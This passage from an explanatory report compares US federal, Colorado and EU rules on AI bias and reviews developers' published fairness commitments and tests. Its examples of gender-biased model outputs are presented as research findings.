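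The comment period on the FTC's proposed policy statement closed on 31 July 2026, and a month later the Federal Register, the government's official journal, still listed it as a proposal. Even a final version would create no new legal duties by itself. BCLP's *Ctrl Alt Deceive FTC Proposes Policy on AI Accuracy Suppression* (2026) describes a policy statement as normally the least binding form of agency guidance. The FTC's statement would influence developers through the threat of lawsuits, and a cautious developer might respond by disclosing its corrections or making fewer of them.

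### Colorado's two laws

The Colorado law that the president's order criticised, Senate Bill 24-205, was passed in 2024 but never took effect. From 30 June 2026, it would have required companies that use AI systems to take steps to prevent algorithmic discrimination (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Elon Musk's company xAI sued to stop it in April 2026. The US Justice Department joined the case, arguing that the law forced developers to discriminate and so violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. A federal court blocked enforcement on 27 April.

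Governor Jared Polis then signed a replacement for the law, *Senate Bill 26-189* (Colorado General Assembly, 2026), on 14 May, and its duties begin on 1 January 2027. According to PPC Land, the April court order also covers any law amending the original, until the state finishes its rules and the court decides the case. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan (2026) still treated 1 January as the deadline in *A view from DC*.

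The new law relies mainly on notice and appeal. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a "consequential decision" in areas such as jobs, education, housing, lending, insurance, health care and essential government services. To materially influence a decision, the technology's output must be more than a trivial factor and affect the outcome.

Anyone who uses such a tool must tell people in advance. If the result goes against someone, the user of the tool has 30 days to explain the decision and the tool's role in plain language. The person can then have wrong personal data corrected and, as far as is commercially reasonable, have a trained human reconsider the decision. The reviewer must have the power to overrule the tool and must not simply accept its answer. Developers must tell their customers about the tool's intended uses, categories of training data,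 and known limitations and risks.

Much of the gender bias that researchers have found falls outside these rules:

| Use of a model | Covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ranking résumés for an employer | Yes, if the ranking affects who gets the job | It influences a decision about employment |
| Suggesting a new employee's pay to an employer | Yes, if the suggestion affects the offer | Pay counts as part of the decision |
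| Advising a user what salary to request | Usually not | The law exempts general chatbots |
| Summarising care notes for a social worker | Usually not | The law exempts summaries for human review that contain no score or recommendation |
| Writing a story about a surgeon | No | It decides nothing about a real person |

The chatbot exemption applies only if nobody markets or intends the product for consequential decisions and its usage policy forbids that use. The exemption for summaries leaves a gap, because a social worker might rely on a summary as much as on a score. In the study of social care notes, Gemma's summaries understated women's health needs without scoring or recommending anything.

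Even for résumés, the new rights may do little to reveal bias. A rejected woman could learn that the employer used a particular tool and ask a person to review the decision, but neither she nor the reviewer would know how the tool would have scored the same résumé under a man's name. The right to correct data doesn't extend to scores. Developers also have a reason not to test for a gender gap, because they would arguably have to report any gap they measured to customers as a known limitation.

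Liability for discrimination may supply a better incentive. In Colorado, developers and the companies that use their tools share liability under the state's existing discrimination law in proportion to their fault, according to a Taiwanese news report (葉, 2026). A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as intended. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) adds that the state's new AI law voids contract terms that make someone else pay for a company's own discrimination. Individuals can't sue under the new law itself. The state attorney general enforces it with fines of up to $20,000 per violation, but until 2030 must first give companies 60 days to fix most problems.

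The state was still writing the detailed rules in the autumn. Under the draft of 6 October, a tool is presumed to have influenced a decision if the decision-maker saw its output and the outcome agreed with it. In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, objects that this confuses correlation with causation. A recruiter who reads a résumé carefully and happens to agree with the software would fall under the rule. The objection is fair, but employers could rebut the presumption by showing that someone had independently reviewed the evidence. Without the presumption, an employer could escape the law by claiming that a human had decided independently. EPIC and two other consumer groups asked the state for stronger rules.

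### Can a company obey both?

The FTC says the replacement law "poses many of the same concerns" as the original, because a developer could still be liable for discrimination that arises when customers use its product. That risk exists, but it is much smaller than under the original law. The duties to give notice, keep records and offer human review don't require anyone to change a model's output. Any remaining pressure to change it comes mostly from discrimination law that would apply even without the new act.

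A company that changes its output can also disclose the change. If a developer adjusts a résumé tool so that names no longer affect scores, and tells employers about the change on the screen where the scores appear, it has removed a possible cause of discrimination without misleading anyone. One ground for implied preemption is that a company can't obey both the state and federal laws, but this developer can. Arnold & Porter note that a court could also strike down a state law for standing in the way of a federal law's purpose. The FTC could argue that Colorado's law makes hidden changes more likely, since some changes to a model are hard to explain fully.

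Disclosure works less well when the correction itself is the legal problem. An employer that openly lowers the pass mark for one gender hasn't deceived anyone, but may still have broken sex discrimination law.

### The European Union's rules on data

The EU's AI Act (2024) addresses bias more directly than either American government does. The systems it classes as "high-risk" include tools for recruitment, admission to education and credit scoring. Article 10 requires developers of these systems to examine their training and test data for biases that could harm people's fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination, and to take suitable measures to detect, prevent and reduce those biases.

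The Act also allows developers to process some sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, when they strictly need it to find and correct bias. A person's sex doesn't count as sensitive data, so developers can usually test whether a system treats women and men differently without this permission, though ordinary privacy law still applies.

These duties concern data, and a clean dataset doesn't guarantee a fair model. Olmo 3's stories shifted towards women even though its fine-tuning data looked nearly balanced. Article 10 refers to discrimination and fundamental rights but sets no standard for fiction, so it would be hard to use against a model whose stories have too many female lawyers.

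As passed, the EU AI Act set 2 August 2026 as the date when its rules for most high-risk uses would begin to apply. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, so the original date may no longer apply. Separate duties for general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Gemini, began to apply in August 2025. Their developers must keep technical documentation that covers, where applicable, their methods for detecting identifiable biases in the data. Regulators can ask for these documents, but the public has no general right to see them.

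### What developers say they aim for

Developers promise fair treatment in their published guidelines but leave most questions about portrayal open. Since 2025, OpenAI's *Model Spec*, which describes how its models should behave, has told them to treat similar cases alike. By default, they should not discriminate by protected traits when responding to a user or representing someone in creative work, unless the law or the context justifies it. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists the equal and fair treatment of all individuals among the many values that Claude should weigh. Google's *AI Principles*, as revised in 2025, commit the company to avoiding unfair bias.

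None of these documents specifies how often a fictional surgeon should be a woman. The *Model Spec* tells the model not to prefer either gender, which could support an equal split. If the job counts as relevant context, the same rule could equally support matching the workforce. Two engineers could therefore both follow the rule and train models that make surgeons women at very different rates.

The most detailed test that a developer has published is OpenAI's *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots* (Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues, 2024), which examined whether ChatGPT answers the same request differently when the user's name suggests a woman or a man. It compared six models on 66 kinds of task. To protect users' privacy, the researchers had another language model read real conversations and judge whether differences between replies reflected a harmful stereotype. For gender, its judgments agreed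 with human raters' more than 90% of the time.

One request was for five simple projects for "ECE". An older model interpreted this as early childhood education when the user had a woman's name, and as electrical and computer engineering when the user had a man's. Harmful stereotypes like this appeared in about 0.1% of replies overall, and in up to about 1% for some kinds of task in the oldest models. Rates were highest in open-ended writing, and post-training reduced them.

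A rate of 0.1% still means about 1,000 replies in every million. The rate also leaves out differences that the judging model didn't label harmful. In stories, for instance, the main character's gender tended to match the gender that the user's name suggested. The study included no current models, and its method would miss a bias that affects every user equally. If ChatGPT made every nurse a woman, the replies to women and men would look the same.

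System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, contain narrower tests. OpenAI's card for GPT-5 and Anthropic's for Claude Opus 4, both from 2025, used a question-answering test called BBQ. A typical item asks whether a woman or a man is bad at mathematics without giving enough information to tell, so the right answer is that nobody can know. Recent models get nearly all such items right, so the test no longer distinguishes between them very well. It also reveals little about how they write stories or give advice. For example, the gap in Claude Sonnet 4.6's salary advice would not show up in a near-perfect score.

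Developers have also begun to publish tests of political even-handedness. Anthropic released one in November 2025 that gives a model matching requests from opposing political sides and compares the answers. The federal memorandum mentions this kind of evidence. The test measures whether a model argues for both sides equally well, but not whether it describes women and men alike.

None of these documents reports the gender balance of ordinary output, which is their largest omission. A developer could easily measure it with the story tests that outside researchers already use. The documents also omit what human raters were told about gender, how many women and men appear in the preferred answers, and whether the present balance is deliberate. Some of this may be commercially sensitive, but the share of women among a model's fictional surgeons isn't, because anyone with an account can estimate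 it. Publishing that share and the intended target would help a developer show that its choice is "readily accessible" to users, as the federal neutrality principle requires.
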